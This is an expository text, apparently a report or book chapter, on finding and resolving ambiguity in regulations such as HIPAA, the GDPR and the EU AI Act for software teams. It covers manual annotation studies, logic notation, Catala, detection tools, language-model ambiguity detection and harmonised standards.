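Massey and colleagues reasoned that emergencies are difficult to define clearly. That is a good reason to leave "emergency" undefined, but it does not show that anyone decided to. In 2003, the comment that CMS answered on this provision was about whether emergency access belonged under access control at all. HHS did not expressly refuse to define "emergency" until seven years later, in the certification rule for health-record software. The word was still probably left undefined on purpose, though this conclusion rests partly on analogy.

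The analogy also has a weakness. In 2014, Massey and colleagues described the certification rule as covering the "break the glass" case, in which a doctor opens a record that is normally off limits, but the Security Rule's examples are mostly of damaged systems. The contingency plan provision lists fire, vandalism, system failure and natural disaster, and HHS's *Is the Security Rule under HIPAA suspended during a public health emergency* gives a similar list. Neither list is presented as complete, so whether the rule covers the unconscious patient is still a question for the lawyer. But the examples give the team a reason to build the offline copy first.

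### Signs that a drafter meant it

As the first entry shows, even experienced researchers can guess wrong about intent. Several kinds of evidence can improve on a guess, and the team should record which kind it used.

An explicit delegation is the strongest evidence that a rule is deliberately abstract. CMS wrote that organisations could implement audit controls as they found necessary in their own risk analyses, and that they should use the same kind of analysis to decide which data to back up. After statements like these, a team need not search for a hidden meaning. It knows that the organisation must decide, but it can't tell from the delegation which decisions a regulator would later accept.

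In EU law, a recital may explain why an article uses open wording, but some recitals state only a general policy, as the GDPR's recital on technological neutrality does.

Drafting history can be more precise because it shows what the drafter changed. The draft Security Rule required a "formal mechanism for processing records". One commenter called this too ambiguous, and CMS agreed and dropped it as unnecessary. CMS made the automatic logoff requirement more open, allowing equivalent measures because it decided that a mandatory logoff was "too specific". An open phrase that survived this kind of review is more likely to be deliberate, provided that somebody raised it. If nobody did, commenters and the agency may both have overlooked it.

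A repeated phrase, such as "establish (and implement as needed)", suggests a standard formula. But drafters can also copy a mistake, and Gluck and Bressman's survey gives reason to doubt that they always use words consistently.

Annotators can also compare the official language versions of an EU law, which are equally authoritative. In Article 17 of the GDPR, "without undue delay" is *unverzüglich* in German and *dans les meilleurs délais* in French. None of the three sets a number of days, so the open wording is not an error in the English version. If only one version is unclear, the translation is more likely to be the cause. Agreement between versions is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because translators often work from a common draft and may carry its faults into every language. The comparison also requires someone who knows the legal vocabulary of both languages, since *unverzüglich*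 has a meaning in German civil law that may differ from its meaning in an EU regulation.

### Connecting the record to the design

A list of ambiguities is most useful when a team can see which parts of its product depend on each one. In 2017, Massey and colleagues proposed showing these dependencies with Use Case Maps, a notation that draws a process as a path from a start point to an end point, with tasks along it. A placeholder called a "stub" stands for a part of the process that has its own, more detailed map.

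The analyst first draws one stub for each subsection of the law, so that the map has the same structure as the text. Section 164.312 has five subsections, so it gets five stubs. The analyst then opens each stub and repeats the process, tagging any ambiguous provision and drawing each clear duty as an ordinary task. Under access control, Massey and colleagues tagged the general duty and three of its four specifications: user identification, emergency access and automatic logoff. They treated the fourth, on encryption, as clear. Another reader might call it incomplete, because it does not specify which stored data to encrypt.

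At the lowest level, the team places the ambiguities themselves on the path, in parallel if it can settle them independently and in sequence if one answer depends on another. The two ambiguities in the emergency access provision are in parallel. Massey and colleagues found four in the audit provision, §164.312(b), some of which had to be settled before others.

The last step links each ambiguity to the parts of the requirements model it affects. In the hospital's case, "during an emergency" would be linked to the requirements for an offline copy and for an override. If HHS later published a definition, the team would follow the links and review only those two requirements. A map that mirrors the law also helps when the law changes. Massey and colleagues point to the 2014 and 2015 editions of the certification criteria for health-record software, which are so similar in structure that a vendor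 could find many of the differences by comparing maps.

They presented this as a vision, without a trial, and had not yet worked out the notation for the links. Kempe and colleagues later dropped the nested maps to simplify the procedure. A small team could probably get most of the benefit from a spreadsheet with a column for the affected requirement numbers.

### Eleven students and the right to erasure

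To test whether developers could carry out the simplified procedure, Kempe and colleagues recruited eleven graduate students at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. All had backgrounds in software development or analysis, and they averaged about three years' work experience. They formed one group of three and two groups of four. Everyone analysed Article 17 of the GDPR, which sets out when people can have their data erased.

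The students used the Ambiguity Heuristics Analysis Builder (AHAB), a browser-based tool the researchers had written. AHAB displays the legal text beside a canvas, where the user creates a node for each ambiguity, fills in its fields and links it to other nodes. It can colour the nodes by any field, for example to show the most severe ambiguities in dark red, and it can load several people's models onto one canvas. It also logs every step, including the creation of nodes that the user later deletes.

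Each student had an individual training session, built a model alone and presented it to their group. In a final session, each group tried to merge its models into one. All eleven students completed their own models, and two of the three groups completed a merged one. Both of these groups discussed the nodes one at a time until they agreed on each. The third group adopted this approach later, had trouble with its video call and ran out of time.

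When presenting their models, seven of the eleven students described the legal text as "confused", "unclear", "complex" or something similar, and difficulty with the language was the most common reason for marking a phrase. One student could not tell at first whether a passage concerned the data subject (the person the data describe) or the controller (the organisation that decides how to use the data). Kempe and colleagues consider such difficulties productive because they lead readers to ambiguities. Sometimes they do, but a clear sentence can also confuse a reader who does not know its terms, and Article 4 of the GDPR defines both "data subject" and "controller".

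Students also had trouble classifying ambiguities. One chose a type, then changed it after rereading the text. Another classed "legitimate grounds" as a semantic ambiguity because people might interpret it differently, which sounds more like the definition of vagueness. Yet four of the five students who answered a closing survey disagreed that identifying and classifying ambiguities was difficult.

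Merging the models was hard mainly because people had to give way to each other. Misclassifying an ambiguity matters less here than omitting one of its possible readings, so if a group disagrees about the type, it could reasonably record both and move on.

In a pilot with two people, both struggled to organise their nodes. One built no model until the researchers supplied examples, then closely copied one of them. The researchers therefore gave no examples in the main study, to avoid steering participants. If a company gives its staff a completed template, some of them will probably find the same ambiguities that the template contains.

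The experiment shows that developers can complete the procedure, but not that they do it well. No lawyer checked the models, and no comparison group worked with ordinary notes. The procedure was also slow, taking three sessions and homework for one of the GDPR's 99 articles, although one student expected the next article to go much faster. Some students who had doubted the exercise's value changed their minds. Of the five survey respondents, four would recommend it to a development team and one probably would not.

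### What a lawyer and auditors made of it

The groups did not carry out the final step of the procedure, which is to present the models to an outsider. Kempe tried this step in her dissertation with other models and other people. Her team modelled a section of Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act and gave the result to Jeff Kosseff, a cybersecurity law professor, who used it to write guidance for developers. This shows that a lawyer can work from such a model. However, Kosseff was on her dissertation committee, and Kempe says that the work is at an early stage and that she did not capture the legal community's view.

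In late 2023 she also held two focus groups, each with three software practitioners, to ask how useful an ambiguity model would be in an audit. Five of the six had more than 20 years' experience, mostly in healthcare. All had been through audits, but only three had conducted any, so the groups represent the people who prepare for audits as much as those who conduct them.

Five participants thought the models useful, and four thought they could serve as evidence of due diligence, meaning reasonable effort to comply. One participant worked with small medical-device companies that have no audit staff. If the engineer who made a decision leaves such a company, nobody may be able to explain the decision to an auditor. Of the two who did not accept the models as evidence, one saw no use for them and the other saw them as a supplement to other documents.

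Even among the supporters, four said that a model could not stand alone, because an auditor would want to know what the company did about each ambiguity. "It's not enough just to say it's unclear," one said. They wanted links to an internal policy, a design decision or a test. Others suggested adding a risk rating or links to audit findings.

Kempe argues that evidence of effort can save money, because HIPAA penalties depend on culpability. By her figures, the annual maximum ranges from $25,000 for a violation that the organisation did not know about to $1.5 million for wilful neglect that it failed to correct. She also points out that an organisation with a model can no longer claim ignorance. A severity 5 entry left open for two years could harm a company more than having no entry, so a team that starts a record has to be prepared to act on it.

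This is weak evidence for a claim about audits. The participants had watched a demonstration but had never built or assessed a model, and Kempe recruited them through colleagues' professional contacts. No auditor has yet reported accepting or rejecting such a model in a real case. The condition the participants set is more persuasive than their approval, because it fits auditors' usual work of checking whether a company followed through on its decisions.

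### How the record goes wrong

Some readers mark too many words as ambiguous. Massey and colleagues marked "contain" in the audit provision, §164.312(b), which covers systems that "contain or use" patient data. They asked whether it meant having access to data or keeping data apart, and considered the word superfluous in the first sense, since any use requires access. But a backup archive contains records that nobody is using, so the word has an ordinary meaning and a purpose. Each entry like this takes up a lawyer's time. A simple filter is to ask the reader for two interpretations that a sensible colleague might implement or, for a vague word, two realistic cases that people would decide differently. Entries that pass this filter, have high severity and are not implementable go to the lawyer first.

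False consensus is harder to detect. Members of a group that has to produce one model may agree only because they defer to the most confident person or want the meeting to end. The merged model then shows less uncertainty than the members had. Having everyone mark the text alone first, as in the Maryland experiment, at least preserves the original disagreements, and the team should keep those individual versions. Real agreement can also be mistaken. Three researchers who had worked on HIPAA for years agreed that the wording "implement as needed" was accidental, but the agency's own commentary suggests it was deliberate.

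The last failure is that teams tend to record what they decided a phrase means without recording that it was ambiguous. Massey and colleagues warn that this hides the ambiguity from anyone who later has to deal with a new regulation, a new customer or the departure of the person who decided. The team should therefore keep the entry after resolving the ambiguity, with the date, the chosen reading, the rejected readings, the approver's name and the requirements that depend on the chosen reading.

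Suppose the hospital decides that "emergency" means a power failure, but writes in its specification only that the system switches to an offline copy after five minutes without mains electricity. Three years later, ransomware locks the records while the power is still on, so the system does not switch. The developer who now maintains it cannot tell whether the original team deliberately excluded ransomware or never thought of it.

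## Detecting unintended ambiguity with logic and language software

Marking ambiguities in a regulation by hand is slow, and readers often disagree about what they find. Since the 1950s, researchers have tried to make the search more systematic. Some rewrite provisions in a notation that shows their logical structure, and others use software to flag wording that may be ambiguous.

### One sentence, two structures

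Randall and Solan (2023), in *Legal Ambiguities*, give the example of a parking sign that reads "Only cars and trucks with permits are allowed". Whether a car without a permit may park there depends on how the reader groups the words. Every vehicle needs a permit if the sign means "(cars and trucks) with permits", but only trucks do if it means "cars and (trucks with permits)". Each word on the sign is clear, so a dictionary does not resolve the ambiguity.

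In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court justices disagreed about how to read the same structure. A statute set a minimum sentence for people with earlier convictions for any of three kinds of sexual offence, and the words "involving a minor or ward" followed the last kind. Lockhart's earlier victim was an adult. Six justices read the phrase as applying only to the last offence, so the minimum applied to him, while the other two read it as applying to all three.

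### Allen's explicit connectives

Parentheses would have resolved the ambiguity in both cases. Allen (1957), in *Symbolic Logic*, proposed that lawyers mark structure just as explicitly. The drafter splits a provision into its elementary statements and joins them with six connectives, writing conditions above a horizontal line and legal consequences below it.

| Connective | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Conjunction | P and Q |
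| Inclusive disjunction | P or Q, or both |
| Exclusive disjunction | P or Q, but not both |
| Negation | Not P |
| Implication | If P, then Q |
| Coimplication | If P, then Q, and if not P, then not Q |

A drafter who reaches the word "or" must choose one of five marks. Four of them mean "and", "that is to say", "one or both" and "exactly one". The fifth is a plain "or", for a drafter who wants to leave the meaning open.

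Allen applied this to an English will that left money to "charitable or benevolent" objects of the executors' choice. English law let executors choose among charities but not among wider causes. In *Chichester Diocesan Fund v. Simpson* (1944), the House of Lords held that "or" allowed gifts that were benevolent but not charitable, so the bequest failed. Either "and" or "that is to say" would have made it valid. Allen had little doubt that a drafter who had to pick a mark would have picked one of those two.

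The difference between implication ("if") and coimplication ("if and only if") is easier to miss. Suppose a hospital's policy lets a doctor open a record if the patient consents. A programmer has to know whether the doctor may ever open it without consent, and the policy leaves this unclear. Courts sometimes, but not always, assume that a legislature that names one condition means to exclude all others.

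Allen found this problem in section 65 of the Uniform Sales Act, a model law for American states. The section let a seller cancel a sale if the buyer had not yet received the goods, had repudiated or seriously breached the contract, and had notice of the cancellation. The wording leaves unclear whether each of these three conditions is essential, so the sentence has 2³ = 8 possible structures. Allen preferred the reading in which none of them is essential, partly because another section gave sellers a different way to cancel.

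### The trouble with "unless"

The word "unless" is also ambiguous. Allen and Engholm (1980), in *The Need for Clear Structure in 'Plain Language' Legal Drafting*, distinguish a weak sense from a strong one. A professor who says students will not get an A unless they write a good paper is using the weak sense. A bad paper rules out an A, but a good paper does not guarantee one, because the exam counts too.

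An engineer faces the same choice with a rule such as "The system shall refuse entry unless the user has a valid badge".

| Does the user have a valid badge? | Weak "unless" | Strong "unless" |
|---|---|---|
| No | Refuse entry | Refuse entry |
| Yes | This rule does not decide | Allow entry |

The two versions differ for a user with a valid badge and a suspended account. A tester who only tries users without badges won't notice the difference. Allen and Engholm thought "unless" usually has the strong sense in legal texts, but in this example the weak sense is safer.

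Rewriting a rule this way can also show that part of it is missing. Allen tried the method on a new version of the insanity defence by Jerome Hall, a leading authority on criminal law. Under Hall's rule, jurors had to decide whether mental disease had left the defendant unable to understand the physical nature and consequences of the act, and whether it had left the defendant unable to realise that the act was morally wrong. Writing in ordinary prose, Hall had overlooked that the rule did not specify what followed if jurors answered yes to one question and no to the other.

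Allen and Engholm also tested whether explicit structure helps readers. They gave lawyers, law students and members of the public either New York's 1978 law on plain language in consumer contracts or a version with explicit structure, and asked ten questions about it. In partial results from 89 people, readers of the explicit version were about 80% more accurate and no slower. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because that group first worked through a memo that explained the format and let them practice using it, while the others saw the memo only after the test.

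*Computer Aided Normalizing and Unpacking* (Allen and Saxon, 1984) later described NORMALIZER, a program that automates part of this work by generating the explicit version of a rule from an expression with parentheses. The analyst still has to place the parentheses, and in doing so chooses between the two readings of the parking sign.

### The British Nationality Act as a program

A logic program can go further than a clear layout, because it can apply the rules to a particular person. The best-known early example is the 1986 work of Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. The British Nationality Act 1981 suited the experiment because much of it consists of definitions. Simplified, its main rule on birth looks like this in a logic program:

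A person is a British citizen **if**
- the person was born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect, **and**
- at the time of the birth, a parent was a British citizen **or** had settled in the United Kingdom.

Turning such a rule into code forces the programmer to ask questions that a reader can overlook. For example, a program cannot look up a father's status "at the time of the birth" if he died a month earlier. Section 48 of the Act covers this case by substituting his status when he died, but if a law has no such provision, the programmer has found a gap in the law itself.

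The program's treatment of missing facts is less visible. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, explains that the program used "negation as failure", treating a statement as false if it could not prove it true. This works well for the Act's rule on abandoned babies, under which a newborn found in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a citizen or settled parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody has shown the contrary, the program reaches the right result.

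Negation as failure works less well for an adult who cannot find out whether a parent had settled in the country. The program cannot prove that the parent had, so it treats the answer as no and rejects that route to citizenship, whereas an official might ask for more evidence. Negation as failure also turns every "if" in the rules into "if and only if", whether or not the drafter intended it. Sergot and colleagues considered this assumption acceptable because legislation often lists every case to which a term applies. That is a reasonable view of a nationality law, but it is an interpretation, and a user who sees only the program's answer would not know that someone had made it.

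The program's logic did not define vague terms. Where the Act requires "good character", the program can prompt its user to enter whether the applicant has it. The programmer then does not have to invent a definition, but the user must answer the hardest question.

### Rules as code

"Rules as code" now refers to projects that write legislation as software, ideally while lawyers are still drafting or interpreting it. Catala is a programming language for this purpose. A lawyer and a programmer sit together and write the code for each article next to the article's text.

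Statutes often state a general rule and put exceptions to it elsewhere. OCaml's *package catala* explains that the Catala language copies this structure. Section 121 of the US tax code, for instance, generally exempts up to $250,000 of profit on the sale of a main home, but up to $500,000 for some married couples. In Catala, the programmer writes the lower figure as the default and the higher one as an exception with its own conditions. If two exceptions apply to the same case and neither has priority, the program stops with an error, and the team has to find out which one takes priority under the law.

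*Catala*, the paper that introduced the language, reports coding section 121 and the French family benefits and finding a bug in the official French software. A later project, *Experience report* (2023), rebuilt the system that calculates French housing benefits. Few earlier projects had tried to reproduce a program that a public agency was already using. Comparing a rebuilt program with the official one is a good way to find ambiguity. If two teams work from the same law and their programs calculate different amounts for the same family, either one team made a mistake or the text allows both results.

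These successes come from tax and benefit law, which suits this approach because the rules are largely arithmetic and programmers can check the program's result against an official figure. Catala's introductory book warns that automating the enforcement of law is "not neutral" for the rule of law or for users' rights, and urges caution with anything other than tax and social benefits. A programmer could write the HIPAA Security Rule in Catala, but would have to encode "reasonably anticipated threats" as a question for the user, as with "good character".

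### Unambiguously wrong

A person who writes a formal version of an ambiguous requirement may choose the right reading or the wrong one, and readers cannot tell which from the notation. Otto and Antón repeat a warning from the requirements researcher Erik Kamsties and colleagues that overstates this risk: using formal methods to remove ambiguity results in an "unambiguously wrong" specification.

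Allen and Engholm's own article contains an example of a statement that is unambiguous but wrong. In *Brekken v. Reader's Digest* (1965), an employment contract was to last twelve months and then renew automatically "unless sooner terminated". An employee who lost his job within the first year argued that these words applied only to the renewals. The court applied them to the whole sentence, so the employer could end the contract at any time. Allen and Engholm set out the court's reading in their explicit format but swapped the conditions. As printed, the contract takes effect if somebody terminates it early and does not take effect if nobody does. A computer would run this version without reporting an error. A footnote in the article states the conditions correctly.

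Most coding errors of this kind are less absurd and therefore harder to notice. For example, one rule requires health-record software to end a session "after a predetermined time of inactivity". A programmer might write that the session ends when the time since the last keystroke or mouse movement reaches a limit. The code will not run until somebody sets the limit, so the programmer will see that the rule doesn't specify one. But the programmer has also assumed that inactivity means not touching the keyboard or mouse, and a surgeon watching a scan may not touch either for twenty minutes. Once the limit is set, the code runs despite this assumption, so nothing prompts the programmer to question it.

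Otto and Antón describe a formal model of the HIPAA Privacy Rule whose developers assumed by default that ambiguous references, and references to other laws, were satisfied. Antón's work on the rule had found that cross-references add important limits on when a provision applies. A program built on that default could therefore approve a disclosure that another section forbids.

Catala's developers proved mathematically that the core steps of its compiler, the program that turns the code into a form a computer can run, are correct. The proof guarantees that those steps preserve what the code means, but not that the code matches the law. Only someone who understands both the code and the law can check that, and Otto and Antón point out that most of the people involved cannot read a formal specification. To help with this, Catala produces a PDF in which lawyers can review the code beside the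 legal text. They are more likely to catch a wrong condition there than in ordinary code, though they too may overlook the surgeon.

### Word lists and grammar patterns

All these methods need a person to rewrite the law first. Software that searches the original wording takes much less work to use. The simplest kind marks each expression that appears on a list of suspicious ones, such as "appropriate", "reasonable" and "as needed". A somewhat better tool also marks grammar that risks ambiguity, such as "A and B with C" or a pronoun that could refer to either of two earlier nouns.

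Precision and recall measure how well such a tool works. Precision is the share of flagged provisions that are truly ambiguous, and recall is the share of truly ambiguous provisions that the tool flags. If a regulation has 100 provisions, of which 20 are truly ambiguous, and the tool flags 30, including 15 of the ambiguous ones, its precision is 50% and its recall is 75%.

- **Precision** is the share of flags that are correct: 15 ÷ 30 = 50%.
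- **Recall** is the share of ambiguous provisions that the tool finds: 15 ÷ 20 = 75%.

Recall and precision each mean little alone. A tool that flagged all 100 provisions would have perfect recall, but its precision would be only 20%, the share of provisions that are ambiguous.

Grammar patterns produce many false alarms because most sentences with two possible structures have only one sensible meaning. "Expired passwords and keyboards" has the same form as "expired passwords and accounts", but readers will apply "expired" only to the passwords. In *Identifying Nocuous Ambiguities in Natural Language Requirements*, Chantree and colleagues (2006) therefore tried to find only "nocuous" ambiguities, those likely to mislead somebody. They collected people's interpretations of phrases with "and" or "or" from requirements documents, and wrote rules to predict which phrases people would read easily,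 based largely on how words are distributed in ordinary text. Many of the rules had high precision, and using them together greatly increased recall.

General English can be a poor guide to a specialised document, though. In *Using Domain-Specific Corpora for Improved Handling of Ambiguity in Requirements*, Ezzini and colleagues (2021) used software that collects Wikipedia articles on the document's subject and takes its word statistics from them. They tested it on the kinds of ambiguity in the parking sign, using 20 industrial documents with more than 5,000 requirements. Average precision was about 80% and average recall about 89%. A later tool from the same group deals with unclear pronouns.

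These scores are good, but they come from engineering documents, and the idea of harmless ambiguity does not transfer easily to law. If every engineer on a project reads a requirement the same way, the project is probably safe. A legal text also has to work when readers want it to mean something else. One judge who ruled against the "charitable or benevolent" will thought its author had obviously meant to leave his money to charity, but the gift still failed.

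### Language models on programming tasks

Large language models don't need a list of patterns, so in principle they can find ambiguities that nobody anticipated. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Orchid, a collection of programming tasks. The researchers used a language model to write four versions of each of 1,304 short tasks from existing tests, one each with a lexical ambiguity, a syntactic ambiguity, a semantic ambiguity and a vague expression. People checked 1,312 of the 5,216 rewritten tasks.

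One of these tasks asks for a program to "remove duplicate occurrences" from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, one programmer might keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Another might remove every number that appears twice and return 1, 3, 5.

The researchers asked five models whether each task was ambiguous. One part of the test used 164 original tasks and 164 vague versions. The share of originals flagged as ambiguous can be calculated from the other two columns.

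| Model | Precision | Recall | Original tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 51% | 99% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 54% | 94% | 82% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 85% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59% | 88% | 63% |
| CodeLlama | 50% | 29% | 29% |

Precision was close to 50% throughout the study. Since half of the tasks were ambiguous, a program that flagged everything would also have scored 50%. Claude 3.5 flagged nearly everything, while CodeLlama flagged original and vague tasks equally often. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 distinguished the two to some extent. In a regulation with 20 ambiguous provisions among 100, GPT-4's rates would give about 17 correct flags and 51 false ones, a precision of 25%.

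On another set of tasks, Claude 3.5 flagged 98% of the syntactic ambiguities, but for 73% it did not correctly identify the unclear words. A lawyer who received such a flag would still have to search the whole provision for the ambiguity.

Orchid contains programming tasks and no law, which limits what it can show about statutes. It also puts a single ambiguity into each short text, whereas a statute may have several that interact. Some of the false alarms may have been justified. The original tasks came from tests whose designers assumed the tasks were clear, and the researchers removed worked examples before rewriting them, which may have made some less clear. The models tested date from March 2023 to December 2024, so their scores are poor evidence of what models can do in late 2026.

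### Language models on Greek statutes

In *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) asked Llama 3.3 to list every ambiguity in the 20 laws that members of the Greek parliament cited most often in 2025, and to assign each ambiguity to one of four categories. The model returned 312 ambiguities.

| Category | Share of flags | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Vague terminology | 45% | "Appropriate measures within a reasonable timeframe" |
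| Executive delegation | 25% | A minister will settle the details later |
| Circular references | 18% | Two provisions that each depend on the other |
| Contradictory clauses | 12% | An exception that cancels the rule |

A word list of 59 patterns, run over the same laws, found 214 cases. The patterns covered only vague terms and delegation, and the model flagged about 218 cases in those two categories. Despite the similar totals, the two methods agreed on only somewhat more than 70% of the cases. Most of the model's extra flags were circular references and contradictions, which a word list cannot find.

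Those are also the categories in which Antonakaki and Ioannidis have the least confidence. They expect that the model sometimes mistook a delayed starting date for a contradiction, and that it missed circular references between two laws. They also saw it flag stock phrases such as "as more specifically defined", which lawyers treat as ordinary cross-references.

No lawyer had checked the 312 flags, so their precision is unknown. When the researchers ran the same prompt three times on five of the laws, each category's share varied by at most three percentage points. The results were consistent, but the model could have repeated the same mistakes in each run. The researchers plan to have two lawyers review 50 of the flagged passages, which would give an estimate of precision but not of how many ambiguities the model missed, because the lawyers would not see unflagged passages.

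The categories also include both unintended and deliberate ambiguity. When a law leaves details to a minister, its drafters clearly chose to do so, and many of the vague terms are probably deliberate too. A team looking for drafting errors would find most of its candidates in the 30% of flags that are least reliable.

### When a model settles the meaning itself

A model that flags too much wastes a lawyer's time, but at least the lawyer knows there is a question. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) are concerned about models that return just one of a term's several legitimate interpretations without mentioning that the question was open. They call this "ambiguity collapse" and note that it bypasses the people and procedures that would normally settle the term's meaning.

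One example is an American insurance case about whether installing a ground-level trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT, which answered that it can. Other prompts produced the opposite answer. A judge would ordinarily compare definitions, weigh the consequences and publish reasons that a higher court could reject. ChatGPT's answer looked like a fact about English, but it depended on a choice about what the word should cover.

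People and institutions also settle unclear terms all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models are different because one model may answer the same question for a great many users, and people often treat its polished reply as final. A chatbot's answer also lacks the identifiable author and route for appeal that an official interpretation usually has.

A developer might ask a language model what "emergency" means in the HIPAA rule on access to records, get the answer "a power failure or system outage", and build an offline copy of the records. The answer is plausible, and the rule's examples support it. But the hospital, which is accountable to the regulator, would not have considered the case of an unconscious patient whose doctor lacks access to the records.

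The developer could have asked for several interpretations, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues themselves suggest. They also describe a method for moderating online content in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy to a case. If the verdicts differ, the case goes to the people who wrote the policy, who may then clarify it. Yang and colleagues similarly advise developers to generate several programs from one requirement and treat differences between them as a warning.

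On one set of tasks in Orchid, pairs of programs written by GPT-4 produced different test results 14% of the time for the original wording and 28% for the ambiguous versions. On a harder set, the figures were 23% and 31%. Disagreement between programs is therefore a real but noisy sign of ambiguity, because mistakes in the programs also cause their results to differ.

Agreement among answers is harder to interpret than disagreement. Ten answers from the same model are not independent, and different models may share a bias from similar training. If they all read "emergency" as a power failure, comparing them won't reveal that the word could also cover an unconscious patient. Gur-Arieh and colleagues consider such agreement more troubling than open disagreement because it makes a contested reading look like the only one.

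Asking a model for alternatives also works better for some kinds of ambiguity than for others. The model can give a complete list of the parking sign's two readings, but for a vague word such as "reasonable" it can only offer borderline cases. In both cases, asking for alternatives addresses the objection that the model hides a choice, but not the objection about who should make that choice. A hospital gains very little if it then lets the model choose from the list.

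### What each method can find

| Method | Finds best | Tends to miss | Work for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit connectives | Unclear "and", "or", "if" and "unless" | Vague words | Rewriting each provision |
| Logic program or Catala | Missing cases, conflicting exceptions | Assumptions built into working code | Coding the law, legal review |
| Word list | Familiar vague terms, delegation | Any wording not on the list | Discarding deliberate or harmless cases |
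| Grammar patterns with word statistics | Phrases that could attach to different words | Gaps and vague terms | Checking the readings against the law |
| Large language model | A wide range, including contradictions between clauses | Unknown for law | Checking every flag |

The methods complement each other. A word list takes almost no effort to run and gives a team its first candidate ambiguities. A language model can add others and suggest possible readings of each. Rewriting provisions with explicit connectives is worth the effort for the few with complicated conditions, and writing them as code is worthwhile where the system will have to calculate the result anyway.

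None of these methods can show from the text alone whether the drafter meant to leave a provision open. The kind of ambiguity is a clue, because vague words are often deliberate, while Allen and Engholm judged that unclear structure is usually inadvertent. But it can mislead, as it did with "establish (and implement as needed)" in the HIPAA rule.

Allen's notation relies on the drafter to indicate intent, and a plain "or" records that the drafter left the point open on purpose. Allen and Saxon's *Exploring Computer-Aided Generation of Questions for Normalizing Legal Rules* likewise requires the drafter to indicate where a rule should be precise and where it should not. An engineer reading a finished statute usually cannot ask the drafter. A language model might correctly report that HHS refused to define "emergency" in the rules for health-record software, but the evidence is the explanation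 HHS published in 2010. The team should find that document and cite it in its record instead of the model's answer.

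## Narrowing an abstract provision with standards, guidance and court rulings

HHS's explanation of "emergency" left the decision to hospitals. Other official sources can be more specific, giving a list of cases, a test method or occasionally a number. A team should look for these before it settles on its own interpretation, because someone with more authority may already have rejected it.

| Source | Legal force | What it can settle | Cost to the team | How it can fail |
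|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Binding | What a term includes | A few hours' reading | The definition contains another open term |
| Recitals | Not binding, but courts use them | The purpose of an article | A few hours' reading | The recital is wider or narrower than the article |
| Delegated acts | Binding | Details that the legislature left to the European Commission | Reading, then watching for changes | The act arrives late |
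| Harmonised standards | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity | Methods, documents, sometimes limits | Buying the text and often months of work | The standard is late or sets no threshold |
| Official guidelines | Not binding | How the regulator reads a phrase | Reading | A court disagrees |
| Court rulings | Binding | The meaning of a disputed phrase | A lawyer's time | The ruling comes years after the system |
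| Regulatory sandboxes | Protection from fines, on conditions | Questions about one system | Months of staff time | The answer covers only the version tested |
| Questions to the regulator | Usually none | A narrow point | A letter and a wait | The answer is too general to use |
| Industry practice | None alone, but evidence of what is reasonable | What competent firms do | Low | The whole industry is behind |

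This order is for searching and does not rank the sources by authority. A court ruling overrides a guideline, so a team that finds a helpful guideline should check whether a court has since ruled on the same phrase.

### Definitions, recitals and delegated acts

The AI Act does not define "sufficiently representative", but Article 3 does define a system's "intended purpose", partly by what the provider writes in its instructions and its promotional and sales materials. Most of the Act's open terms depend on that purpose, so a brochure that recommends a CV ranker "for every industry" can widen the group of applicants for whom the ranker must be accurate.

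Recitals have no binding force and cannot justify departing from an article, as the EU Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998). Relying on a recital alone can therefore mislead. Recital 7 of the European Union's Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in 2026, ties a component's safety function to its purpose "as determined by the provider". The definition itself also covers any component whose failure endangers people. A lift manufacturer who read only the recital might miss this and conclude that software sold to make the doors close faster is not a safety component.

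A delegated act is a binding set of rules that the Commission adopts, under a power given by a law, to supplement or amend that law's less essential parts. The Omnibus requires the Commission to adopt one by 2 August 2027. The act will specify which duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 the Commission will limit for products, such as medical devices, whose own safety laws already give equal protection. It could make clear exactly which duties apply to a manufacturer, but until the Commission adopts it, the manufacturer may be building for duties that will not fully apply.

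### How a European standard gets its legal force

Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly stated "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about EU institutions, describes how this works for AI. The process has five steps:

1. The legislature states an essential requirement, such as an "appropriate level of accuracy".
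2. The Commission sends a standardisation request to one or more of the three recognised European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which are private bodies.
3. A committee writes the standard. For AI this is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. The draft goes out for public comment, and then the organisations' national members vote on it.
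4. The Commission checks the finished text against the law and its own request.
5. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers.

A provider that invents its own method for testing data must persuade an authority that the method satisfies Article 10. If the provider instead follows a listed standard on data, the presumption means that the authority must show why the system still falls short. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so a standard on data gives no protection on accuracy.

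Harmonised standards are voluntary, but some product laws let a manufacturer that has applied them assess its own product. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has also applied standards covering all the AI Act's requirements for such systems, or "common specifications", which the Commission can write when standards are missing or inadequate. Otherwise it must use an outside assessor, which can be expensive. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls harmonised standards "the cornerstone" of efficient compliance with the Act.

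For its final check, the Commission will use criteria it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests, and avoid interpreting the legal requirements. These criteria are hard to satisfy together when the law requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, because removing every arbitrary choice about the level means interpreting "appropriate".

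The drafters will probably standardise how a provider chooses, measures and reports accuracy but leave the figure to the provider, because one threshold could hardly suit both CV screening and tumour detection. Such a standard would still save a team a lot of argument about method.

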